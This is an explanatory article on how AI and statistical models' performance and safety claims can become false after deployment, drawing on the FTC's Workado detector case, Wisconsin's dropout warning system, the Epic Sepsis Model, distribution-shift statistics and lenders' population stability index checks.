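# Keeping AI performance and safety claims true after deployment

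## What a performance or safety claim asserts

Developers usually test an AI system before release and publish the results, for instance that a medical model ranks patients correctly by risk or that a chatbot rarely gives dangerous advice. A performance claim is a statement that a given system reaches a given level on a given measure, for given cases, conditions and dates. A safety claim is a statement that a harmful event stays below a given rate or severity under given conditions. Buyers and regulators rely on these claims for months or years after the test, while the cases change, users learn how the system behaves, and the developer updates it. Much of what people know about this problem comes from lenders and hospitals, which faced it with their statistical models well before chatbots existed.

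In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, settled a case about such a claim with Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy on output from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said the tool was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the tool used a free model that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis. The students had trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. On a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text, their best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado ran no tests of its own on the marketing copy and other plain prose that its customers mostly submitted.

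The FTC's final *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, bars Workado from advertising how well any AI-detection product works unless it has reliable evidence, both when it first makes the statement and each time it repeats it. Workado must keep its test data and its reasons for thinking the data suit the expected use, and it had to email its subscribers about the settlement. The company neither admitted nor denied the charges. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to also require independent testing, but the agency declined.

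### The parts of a claim

*Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, which the students Nicolai Sivesind and Andreas Winje posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reported 98.2% accuracy for this detector on research abstracts. Their test was sound within its scope. A full statement of the result would include the system version, the measure, the population of cases, the conditions of use, the period and the margin of uncertainty. Workado's advertisement kept the number but left out most of these details. Omitting any one of them can make a true result misleading.

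A performance claim applies to a particular version of a model, which the model's name may not identify. The students published twelve detectors, several of them built on the same base model, RoBERTa. On research abstracts, the RoBERTa detector trained on abstracts had an F1-score of 98.2%, while the one trained on a mixture of abstracts and Wikipedia text scored 82.9% (F1 combines the share of AI texts caught with the share of flags that are correct). Someone who quotes a score for "the RoBERTa detector" could mean either. Commercial models can also be hard to identify by name. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), an audit of published test results for 5,816 models, gives the example of one model that appears in different places as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4".

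The FTC itself confused two measures. When it announced the proposed settlement in April 2025, it put the tool's accuracy on general text at 53 percent, and an official remarked that the tool "did no better than a coin toss". But the complaint gives 53.2% as the share of AI-written texts that the tool caught, not its accuracy, which is the share of all texts it classified correctly. If the students' test held equal numbers of human and AI texts, and both figures come from that test, then the tool correctly passed about 96% of the human texts, whereas a coin toss would have passed about half. A single accuracy figure doesn't show that the tool was poor at catching AI text but fairly good at not flagging human text.

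Workado's claim failed mainly on population, because marketing copy differs from research abstracts. Subtler mismatches of this kind are common. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a guide to evaluation statistics. Its summary, NIST's *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a test's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Evaluators often report one number without saying which they mean. The name of a test can also mislead. Reuel and colleagues trace a score of 0.994 "on MATH", a set of mathematics problems, to a smaller test called MATH-500.

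Conditions of use cover everything about how people run the system, including the length of the input, the settings and any earlier changes to the text. The students scored whole abstracts, while Workado's product coloured a customer's text sentence by sentence. Such differences can matter a good deal. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors and found that one, Pangram, largely kept its performance on passages under 50 words and on text put through "humanizer" tools, which rewrite AI prose to escape detection. The performance of the other three varied from case to case. For language models, the relevant conditions include the wording of the prompt and the limit on output length. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the reported results they grouped lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

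If a claim has no date, readers may assume that it covers whatever exists when they read it. Workado's advertisements, which ran until June 2024, named Claude, Bard and GPT-4, although the students had not trained the detector on output from any of them.

Uncertainty is the easiest part of a claim to calculate and also the easiest to over-trust. The students' test used 3,000 abstracts, so a 95% confidence interval (a range built so that it would contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests) runs about half a percentage point either side of 98.2%. The interval accounts for chance in which abstracts were drawn, but it doesn't cover other kinds of writing. On non-academic text, the best accuracy the students measured was about 24 points lower. Even among similar questions, NIST found that the interval for generalized accuracy, which covers the larger set of questions a benchmark represents,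 is wider than the interval for accuracy on the benchmark itself. As a result, some pairs of language models differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the larger set.

### How developers measure a model

A developer fits a model to *training data*, which are past cases with known outcomes. Fitting means adjusting the model to reduce its *loss*, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. A model can do well on the cases it was fitted to and poorly on others, so the developer holds some cases back as *validation data* and checks the model on those. *Deployment* means using the model on cases that nobody selected for a test.

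A predictive model's *calibration* is how closely its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the people to whom a calibrated model gives a 90% chance of an outcome, about 90% have it. *Discrimination*, a separate quality, is how well the model ranks people who will have the outcome above those who will not. Its usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen person with the outcome above a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

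Suppose a school has ten pupils with good attendance, nine of whom will graduate, and ten with poor attendance, six of whom will graduate. Three models forecast each pupil's chance of graduating. Loss here is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for graduating, 0 for not). For accuracy, a forecast above 50% counts as a prediction that the pupil will graduate.

| Model | Forecast, good attendance | Forecast, poor attendance | Loss | AUC | Accuracy |
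|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 0.165 | 0.70 | 75% |
| B | 70% | 40% | 0.205 | 0.70 | 65% |
| C | 75% | 75% | 0.188 | 0.50 | 75% |

Model A is calibrated and ranks the pupils fairly well. Model B ranks them exactly as A does but understates everyone's chances by 20 points. Model C gives every pupil the average chance, so it is calibrated overall but cannot tell one pupil from another. A and C have equal accuracy, and C has a lower loss than B. But a school with ten tutoring places would choose the same pupils with A or B, while its choice with C would be no better than random. Which model is best depends on how someone will use the forecast, and anyone who reports only one measure has already decided that for the reader.

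### Performance, safety and benefit

A system can perform well on average and still make one particular error unacceptably often. For a text detector, the harmful error is a false accusation. Editors now use imperfect detectors to screen submissions, and some writers say they were falsely accused (Johnston 2026, *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*). Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution first cap such errors, for example by requiring that a detector flag no more than 0.5% of human-written texts, and only then compare how much AI text each detector catches. Such a cap becomes a safety claim when it is stated for a specific population and conditions. Of the four detectors they tested, only Pangram met the cap without losing its ability to catch AI text.

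The students' detector was 98.2% accurate on abstracts, as claimed, but even there, a claim that it flags at most 0.5% of human-written texts would have been false. Its published scores imply that it flagged about 3.3% of the human-written abstracts, more than six times that limit, assuming that half of the test abstracts were human-written. Safety claims about rare events also need more evidence than their wording suggests. To support the 0.5% limit with 95% confidence, a tester needs roughly 600 human-written texts in a row without a false alarm.

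The claim that using a system benefits anyone is separate from both performance and safety claims. It compares outcomes when people act on the model's output with outcomes when they do not, so no test-set score can establish it. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) is a well-documented example.

Wisconsin's education department launched DEWS in 2012. The system used more than 40 facts about each student in grades 5 to 8 and their school to estimate the student's probability of graduating from high school on time, then labelled the student low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the eighth-grade predictions with the outcomes of about 215,000 students. Nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and fewer than 70% at high risk.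 The AUC was 0.80, which is respectable but below the 0.86 that an earlier paper on the system had estimated.

The scores were badly calibrated in the same way as model B's, consistently understating the chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues call this benign because schools use the scores to rank students, and the ranking was good. Their own breakdown by race makes this hard to accept without qualification. Among groups of students with an 80% graduation rate, White students had scores of around 0.35 and non-White students closer to 0.6, so a school that started with the lowest scores would reach the White students first even though the risk was equal. The news site The Markup used another measure and reported that DEWS was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time. This is compatible with a good ranking because high-risk students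 failed to graduate far more often than others, even though most of them graduated.

Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to estimate whether the DEWS labels helped students. The labels went to students who were already struggling, so simply comparing labelled with unlabelled students would be misleading. DEWS assigned its labels by a fixed cut-off on a continuous score, so students just on either side of the cut-off were nearly alike except for the label, and a jump in graduation rates there estimates the label's effect. Being labelled high rather than moderate risk raised the chance of on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% interval −2.0 to 11.6). The estimated increase from being labelled moderate rather than low risk was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

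The data are consistent with both a worthwhile gain and no gain, so it would be wrong to report either that "DEWS raises graduation by five points" or that it has no effect. The data also cover only students near the cut-offs, 1,888 of them in the first comparison. In the 2025 conference version, Perdomo and colleagues still say they cannot reliably rule out that there was no benefit.

One plausible reason for a weak effect lies outside the model. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that schools had no prescriptive guidance on what to do about a score, and that nobody systematically recorded what they did. THE Journal's *Study* (2017) describes a controlled study of a different early-warning system, in 73 schools, that found improvements in chronic absenteeism and course failure. Perdomo and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same trial,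 mention only a small improvement in absenteeism and no effect on suspensions or low grades. The trial ran for one year, too short to show any effect on graduation.

A better model might not have helped Wisconsin much either. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on all the available data and another only on facts about schools and districts, then looked at the 11% of students whom each rated most at risk. Of the students picked by the first model, 61% graduated, compared with 68% for the second. If tutoring raises the chance of graduating by the same few percentage points for any student whose graduation is in real doubt, both lists lead to about the same number of extra graduates. This conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, and the second list misses struggling students in good schools. Still, Wisconsin seems to have been short of effective help, since it already had a serviceable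 way of finding the students who needed it.

### How a true claim becomes false

Workado had no test results for marketing copy to support its claim on the day it first made it. The harder problem is a claim that starts out true, which can fail in four ways:

- The cases change, as when a detector tested on one generation of chatbots meets text from the next (a form of distribution shift).
- People adapt to the model, as when writers run AI text through a humanizer before submitting it.
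- The model's outputs alter the outcomes or the data used to judge it, as when a high-risk label brings a student tutoring and the student then graduates.
- Someone changes the system, as when a company replaces the model behind a product and keeps the old accuracy figure.

No developer can promise that none of this will happen, so a claim can be honest without staying true forever. A claim is honest if it was true when the developer made it, and if the developer states its conditions and corrects it when those conditions no longer hold. The students' page met the first two requirements by naming the texts behind each score. Workado's advertisement met neither, and the company stopped making the claim only after the test results it relied on had been public for some time.

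## Distribution shift: when the data in use differ from the data tested

An unchanged model can become less accurate when the cases it receives stop resembling the cases it was tested on. Statisticians classify such distribution shifts by which part of the data has changed. X stands for the inputs, meaning everything the model receives about a case, and Y stands for the outcome it predicts. P(X) describes how common each kind of input is, P(Y) how common each outcome is, and P(Y given X) how likely an outcome is for a given input.

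*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines three kinds of shift in the inputs X and outcomes Y, with medical examples. In *covariate shift*, P(X) changes but P(Y given X) does not. A hospital might use a model built on elderly patients for younger ones, in whom the same symptoms are just as likely to indicate disease. In *label shift*, P(Y) changes but P(X given Y) does not. During an outbreak, more people have the disease but their symptoms are the usual ones. In *concept shift*, P(Y given X) changes, as when new guidelines lead doctors to diagnose the same patient differently. The strict definition of concept shift holds P(X) fixed, but in practice the inputs often change too.

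The kind of shift determines which figures in a claim still hold. Two such figures are sensitivity, the share the model flags among cases with the outcome, and specificity, the share it leaves unflagged among cases without the outcome.

| Shift | What stays the same | Figures that survive | Figures that can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | P(Y given X) | Error rate for each kind of input; calibration, if the predicted probabilities were right for each kind of input | Overall accuracy, sensitivity, specificity, AUC |
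| Label | P(X given Y) | Sensitivity, specificity, AUC | Overall accuracy, calibration, share of alarms that are correct |
| Concept | P(X), in the strict case | Share of cases flagged | Any figure that depends on outcomes |

### Three worked examples

Suppose a model makes errors on 5% of cases in group A and 20% of cases in group B. Its developer tests it on a mix of 80% A and 20% B and publishes an error rate of 8% (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20). A customer whose cases are half A and half B will see an error rate of 12.5%. This is covariate shift, and the developer could have predicted the new figure without collecting any new outcomes. If the developer publishes the error rate for each group, customers can calculate the rate for their own mix.

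A diagnostic model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity shows the effect of label shift. Among 1,000 patients of whom 10% are ill, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 ill patients and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 healthy ones, so two alarms in three are correct. If only 1% are ill, it correctly flags 9 patients and wrongly flags about 50, so only about 15% of alarms are correct. Overall accuracy rises only slightly, from 94.5% to 95%, so someone monitoring accuracy alone would miss the change. Calibration also fails, because a flagged patient's chance of being ill has fallen from 67% to 15%. A developer who knows the new prevalence can easily correct the calibration. The odds of illness in the population have fallen by a factor of 11, from 1:9 to 1:99, so the odds for a flagged patient fall by the same factor, from 2:1 to 2:11.

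Real cases usually involve more than one kind of shift. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven models for predicting acute kidney injury. The models kept ranking patients about as well as before, but their calibration got worse. Guan and colleagues attribute the decline to changes both in how often the injury occurred and in how the predictors related to it, although label shift alone would produce the same pattern.

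Label shift also affects the testing of language models, because developers often use one model to judge whether another's answers are right. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 95% of wrong ones, and it accepts 47.5% of a new model's answers. The judge's error rates then imply that 50% of the new model's answers are right. A developer might instead take an earlier, hand-checked set of answers, find what share of the accepted and of the rejected ones were right, and apply those shares to the new model's accepted and rejected answers. If 75% of the answers in the earlier set were right, this method overestimates the new model's accuracy at 59%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reports simulations in which a correction based on the judge's error rates stayed unbiased as the accuracy in the hand-checked set varied from 25% to 75%. Most earlier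 corrections assume that the hand-checked answers and the new model's answers have the same accuracy.

If group B's error rate in the two-group example rises from 20% to 30%, while the mix stays at 80/20 and the inputs do not change, the overall error rate rises to 10% and the published 8% is false. The developer cannot detect this by comparing new inputs with old ones, whether with a sophisticated statistical test or with the population stability index (PSI) that lenders rely on, because the inputs are the same. The model's outputs have not changed either, since the model computes them from the inputs.

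Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, introduced distribution shifts into a public dataset of about 590,000 transactions, some of them fraudulent. Monitoring that didn't use outcomes detected the changes in the inputs every time, but did not detect the change that affected only how inputs related to fraud. It is mathematically impossible for such monitoring to detect that kind of change, so the experiment illustrates this limit more than it tests it. But the scenario is realistic, since fraudsters try to look like ordinary customers.

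### Reweighting old results for a new population

The sum for groups A and B is a simple case of *importance weighting*, which estimates a model's loss on new data from its old test results:

expected loss on new data = average over old data of [w(X) × loss], where w(X) = P_new(X) / P_old(X)

Each old case counts more if its kind is now more common and less if its kind is now rarer. When the mix goes from 80/20 to 50/50, cases from group A get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and cases from group B get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The estimated error rate is 0.8 × 0.625 × 5% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 20% = 12.5%, as before. For label shift, the same method works with outcomes in place of inputs, using weights of P_new(Y) / P_old(Y).

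The formula for inputs holds under two conditions, one of which is that P(Y given X) has not changed. If the mix moves to 50/50 while group B's error rate rises to 30%, reweighting still gives an error rate of 12.5%, but the true rate is 17.5%. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that standard tests for covariate shift assume this too, and that in practice people usually can't verify it without testing for it explicitly, which requires outcome data.

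The other condition is overlap, meaning that every kind of input in the new data must also occur in the old. If customers bring cases from a group C that the test never included, calculating the weight for group C would require dividing by zero, and the old results provide no evidence of how the model performs on that group. Thin overlap also makes the estimate unreliable. If group B had supplied only 10 of 1,000 test cases, half of the estimate for a 50/50 mix would depend on those ten, and one more error among them would change it by five percentage points.

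### Why unlabelled data cannot confirm a claim

Unlabelled data are inputs whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Card companies may wait days or weeks to learn which payments were fraudulent, and hospitals may wait months or years for some outcomes, so a check that needs only inputs would be very useful. But such a check can't confirm a claim about a model's errors on its own. For example, finding that the mix of groups A and B is still 80/20 doesn't confirm that the model's error rate is at most 9%.

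1. A check without new outcomes has only three things to work with: the old test results, the model and the new inputs. The model's new outputs add nothing, because they follow from the inputs.
2. Two situations can match in all three respects and still differ in their outcomes. Group B's error rate might be 20%, or it might have risen to 30%.
3. The check gives the same result in both situations, since it has the same material to work with.
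4. The claim is true if group B's error rate is 20% (8% overall) and false if it is 30% (10% overall).
5. The check is therefore wrong in one of the two situations, unless someone has ruled that situation out by assumption.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on new data can be identified only if the old data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine a single P(Y given X) for the new data. More old data or new inputs wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes perfect knowledge of both distributions.

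The second step is the most open to dispute. A developer may have good reason to think that group B's error rate hasn't jumped to 30%, for instance because the outcome depends on stable biology. That may well be right, but it is an assumption about P(Y given X), and anyone making a claim that depends on it should state it. One could also dispute the first step with other evidence, such as complaints or an expert's review of some cases, which helps because it carries information about outcomes.

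Input checks are still worth running because they can show when a developer should look more closely. A change in the inputs doesn't show that a claim has failed, though, since a model may do just as well on the new ones. Dolin and colleagues therefore recommend separate tests for whether the data have changed and whether performance has dropped.

A clear change in the inputs may not show which kind of shift took place. Suppose the only input is the result of a medical test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the share of patients who test positive falls from 13.5% to just under 6%. This could be label shift, with the illness dropping from 10% of patients to 1%, in which case about 15% of positive results are now correct. It could also be covariate shift, with fewer patients of the kind who test positive coming in, in which case two in three positive results are still correct. The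 inputs are identical either way. Garg and colleagues prove for a similar case that a method that is right under covariate shift must be wrong under label shift, and vice versa.

A developer can use a modest number of outcomes to detect a rise in the error rate that no quantity of inputs alone would reveal. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in group B's error rate from 20% to 30%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a developer needs outcomes for roughly 110 cases from group B. The same test on the overall error rate, with cases drawn at random from both groups, needs about 1,200.

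### Estimating accuracy from a model's confidence

A developer might be able to estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its confidence alone, since confidence ought to fall on unfamiliar cases. Many classifiers output a probability for the answer they choose, and if those probabilities are calibrated, average confidence equals accuracy. Garg and colleagues propose a refinement called average thresholded confidence (ATC). Suppose a model is right on 92% of its test cases. The developer finds the confidence level that 92% of those cases exceed, say 0.7, then calculates the share of new cases that exceed 0.7. If 85% do, the estimated accuracy on the new data is 85%.

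On mild shifts this works rather well. *ALSA* (2025) compares several estimators on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. On one newly collected version of the set, ATC's estimates were off by an average of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for plain average confidence. On another, ATC was off by 4.6 points and average confidence by 8.0. The paper's own new estimator was off by 0.6 points on that second version, but by 5.1 on artificially corrupted images, where ATC was off by 2.3. No estimator was best in every test, as expected if each depends on its own assumption about the shift.

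The errors are much larger for figures other than accuracy. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) tested existing estimators under 197 shifts in everyday photographs and images of skin lesions. The average error was about 7 points for accuracy, 20 for sensitivity and 31 for precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct. The paper's own method, which adjusts confidence separately for each class, reduced these errors to about 6, 15 and 27 points. When the new data contained only the two rarest of ten classes, existing estimates of accuracy were off by 27 points, and the adjusted ones by 22. Even the adjusted estimate of precision, with its average error of 27 points, would be of little use to a hospital checking whether two in three alarms are still correct.

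The approach fails entirely under concept shift. If the model was 80% confident on group B's cases when it got 80% of them right, it will still be 80% confident when it gets only 70% right, because the inputs are the same. The estimated error rate stays at 8% while the true one is 10%. Solozobov observes that confidence-based estimates typically overstate performance in this situation, which is when people most need them to be accurate.

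Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method works best when the new data come from a similar population and follow the same labelling standard, and they recommend checking a small labelled sample if the shift may be severe. Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, make labelling part of the method. They estimate performance on the assumption that the data change gradually, and use the uncertainty of that estimate to choose which cases someone should label. This seems a better use of confidence than treating it as a substitute for outcomes. Some of the labelled cases should still be chosen at random, because a concept shift can occur where neither the model nor the estimator shows any uncertainty.

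### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe, often fatal response to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. According to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation, the company based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

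*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. With alerts set at a score of 6 or higher, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time.

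Distribution shift may not fully explain the gap between Epic's results and those of the University of Michigan researchers, because they measured different things. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing records to identify sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the federal government's and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

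Epic defended the model in a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, saying that a higher alert threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses and reduce false positives. But at a higher threshold the model would also miss more sepsis cases, and its AUC would still be 0.63, because the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

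Performance also depended on the hospital. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined 11 independent results for the original model and got a pooled AUC of 0.65. The results ran from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. Nine of them came from one study of a single hospital network and covered that whole spread, so differing definitions are unlikely to explain it.

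Another weakness was that the model's inputs included antibiotics, so a high score could partly reflect the doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* describes a 2024 follow-up in which the model did no better than chance when it used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment.

Epic released a redesigned version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own records, and reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. This claim has held up much better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each tuned the model, and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The original version, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. With thresholds set to catch 60% of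 sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. But catching 60% required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or face many more false alarms. The results exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and without a blood count, when the model's scores are unreliable. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations using the new version and more than 100 still using the original.

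Even for the new version, the AUC depends heavily on how researchers define and count sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 encounters and scores, and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested an untuned copy on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, without showing clinicians the scores. The AUC was 0.86 when calculated from the highest relevant score in each stay. When each hour's score was tested on whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every correct one.

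The Tufts figures also show how badly the label-shift assumption can fail on real patients. Sepsis occurred in 7.0% of stays by patients over 69 and 0.7% of stays by patients under 34. If the groups had differed only in how common sepsis was, the model's specificity would have been the same in both, but it was 68% for the older patients and 99% for the younger ones, presumably because many older patients without sepsis are ill in ways that resemble it. Someone who corrected the older group's results only for prevalence would have predicted that about 1% of alerts for the younger group would be correct. The actual figure was 23%, higher than the 14% for the older group.

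## How lenders check whether a credit model still works

A lender can tell which of its loans went unpaid, whereas researchers can disagree about when a hospital patient developed sepsis. But the lender often has to wait a year or more to find out, and it never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. While they wait, lenders run a series of weaker checks.

A *scorecard* is a model that turns facts about a loan applicant, such as income, debts and past missed payments, into a score for the risk of default. Default usually means falling at least 90 days behind on payments within a fixed period, often 12 months. Suppose a lender builds a scorecard from the loans it made in 2022. The last of those loans reach 12 months at the end of 2023, and the lender starts using the scorecard in mid-2024. It can then run these checks:

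| Time since launch | New information | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weeks | Applications and their scores | Input stability | A change in how often similar applicants default |
| 3 to 6 months | Missed payments | Early arrears | Defaults that come later |
| 12 months or more | Defaults | Back-testing: comparing predicted with actual defaults | How rejected applicants would have done |

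The first back-test takes place in mid-2025, when the oldest loans in the development sample are about three and a half years old.

### The population stability index

To check input stability, the lender sorts applicants into bands by score and compares each band's share of applicants with its share in the development sample. The population stability index (PSI) combines the differences into one number:

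PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A band adds to the total only if its share has changed, whether up or down. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the index's name and its usual thresholds to a 1994 work by Lewis. By his rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean the lender has to rebuild the model.

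Take a scorecard with four bands, and assume for now that the lender approves everyone:

| Band | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (riskiest) | 25% | 35% | 0.034 | 12% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 0 | 6% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 | 3% |
| 4 (safest) | 25% | 15% | 0.051 | 1% |

The PSI is about 0.085, which counts as stable. But even if every band keeps its old default rate, expected defaults rise from 5.5% of loans to 6.6%, an increase of a fifth. The scorecard is still sound, because this is covariate shift and each band's rate is still right. However, a claim that 5.5% of borrowers will default is now false, and a lender that set its interest rates by that figure may lose money. If 16 points moved from the safest band to the riskiest, the PSI would be about 0.24, just below the threshold for a rebuild, and expected defaults would be 7.3%.

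The formula also doesn't account for how risky each band is. If the ten points had moved the other way, from band 1 to band 4, the PSI would still be 0.085, but expected defaults would fall to 4.4%. (Even that lower figure might be misleading, since some applicants learn what raises a score without becoming safer borrowers.) Whenever a lender calculates the PSI, it should therefore also recalculate the expected default rate, using the old default rate for each band.

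### Telling a shift from noise

The PSI thresholds of 0.10 and 0.25 do not vary with the lender's number of applicants. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million samples at each of several sample sizes and recorded how often the PSI reached 0.25. They used five or ten bands, each with an equal share of applicants when the model was developed. They ran the simulations with no shift in the population and with a moderate shift, for which the true PSI was 0.1.

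| Sample size | No shift, 5 bands | No shift, 10 bands | Moderate shift, 5 bands | Moderate shift, 10 bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

With 50 borrowers and ten bands, a lender following the rule would rebuild its model almost a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed. Chance alone produces an average population stability index (PSI) of about (bands − 1) / borrowers, which here is 9/50 = 0.18. This is a practical problem because some bank portfolios contain fewer than 100 borrowers.

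Potgieter and colleagues' other conclusion, that the rule misses real shifts in large samples, is less clear-cut. A shift with a true PSI of 0.1 is by design below the rebuild threshold of 0.25, so a large sample that measures it accurately shouldn't trigger a rebuild. It would often trigger an investigation, because 0.1 is the lower threshold. The simulation does show that 0.25 is a lax limit for a lender that cares about shifts of this size. In the four-band example, a slightly smaller shift meant a fifth more defaults.

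Their proposed replacement, the population resemblance statistic (PRS), is the sum over all bands of (new share − old share)² / old share. For the four-band example it comes to 0.080, close to the PSI. The two differ mainly in how their thresholds are set. For the PRS, the lender decides how much change in any band's share it will tolerate, and what multiple of that change would justify a rebuild. It then calculates amber and red thresholds from these choices, the number of borrowers and bands, and the limits it sets on the risk of a false alarm and of a miss. With 1,000 applicants and the settings that Potgieter and colleagues used on real portfolios, the red threshold is about 0.011, so the example that passed as stable under the old rule would be far above it.

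This may be an overcorrection, because the recommended tolerance is a multiple of the sampling error and so shrinks as the portfolio grows. For 50 borrowers in five bands, red corresponds to a shift of about four borrowers per band, or 8% of the portfolio. For 10,000 borrowers in 20 bands, the shift is about 31 borrowers per band, or 0.3% of the portfolio. A large lender could rebuild models over shifts too small to matter, which the method was meant to prevent.

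It would be more useful to start from how much a shift could change the expected default rate. Potgieter and colleagues show that if no band's share changes by more than a given amount, the expected default rate changes by at most that amount times the sum of the bands' default rates. In the four-band example, the default rates add up to 22%, so a tolerance of two percentage points per band keeps the expected default rate within 0.44 percentage points of the old one.

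Another approach is to put error bars on the PSI. In *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk*, Burakov and Sudjianto (2026) derive a standard error for the PSI and apply it to public data on applications to the lender Home Credit. They tracked one input, the number of credit inquiries about each applicant, week by week. The PSI jumped in April 2020, but lockdown had cut applications to as few as 82 in a week, so the 95% confidence band was very wide. A smaller rise began in May and persisted, with the band staying above zero. They treat the April spike as noise and the later rise as real drift. They used a 10% sample of the data, so the full data would give narrower bands.

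Their reading of the two episodes is plausible, but a confidence band that stays above zero is weak evidence of drift. The PSI is never negative, and chance alone pushes it above zero. With five bands and no shift, their formula would put the whole confidence band above zero in roughly four samples out of ten. It is safer to compare the PSI with the values that chance produces. Under the same conditions, one sample in 20 has a PSI above about 0.12 with 82 applicants, or above about 0.01 with 1,000. The better evidence for drift after May 2020 is that the rise lasted.

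### Early arrears and back-testing

Missed payments are the first outcomes a lender sees. After three months, it can count how many new loans in each score band are at least one payment behind, and compare this with the loans used to build the model when they were also three months old. The ages have to match because borrowers take time to fall behind. Otherwise, a fast-growing lender can look healthy only because most of its loans are new.

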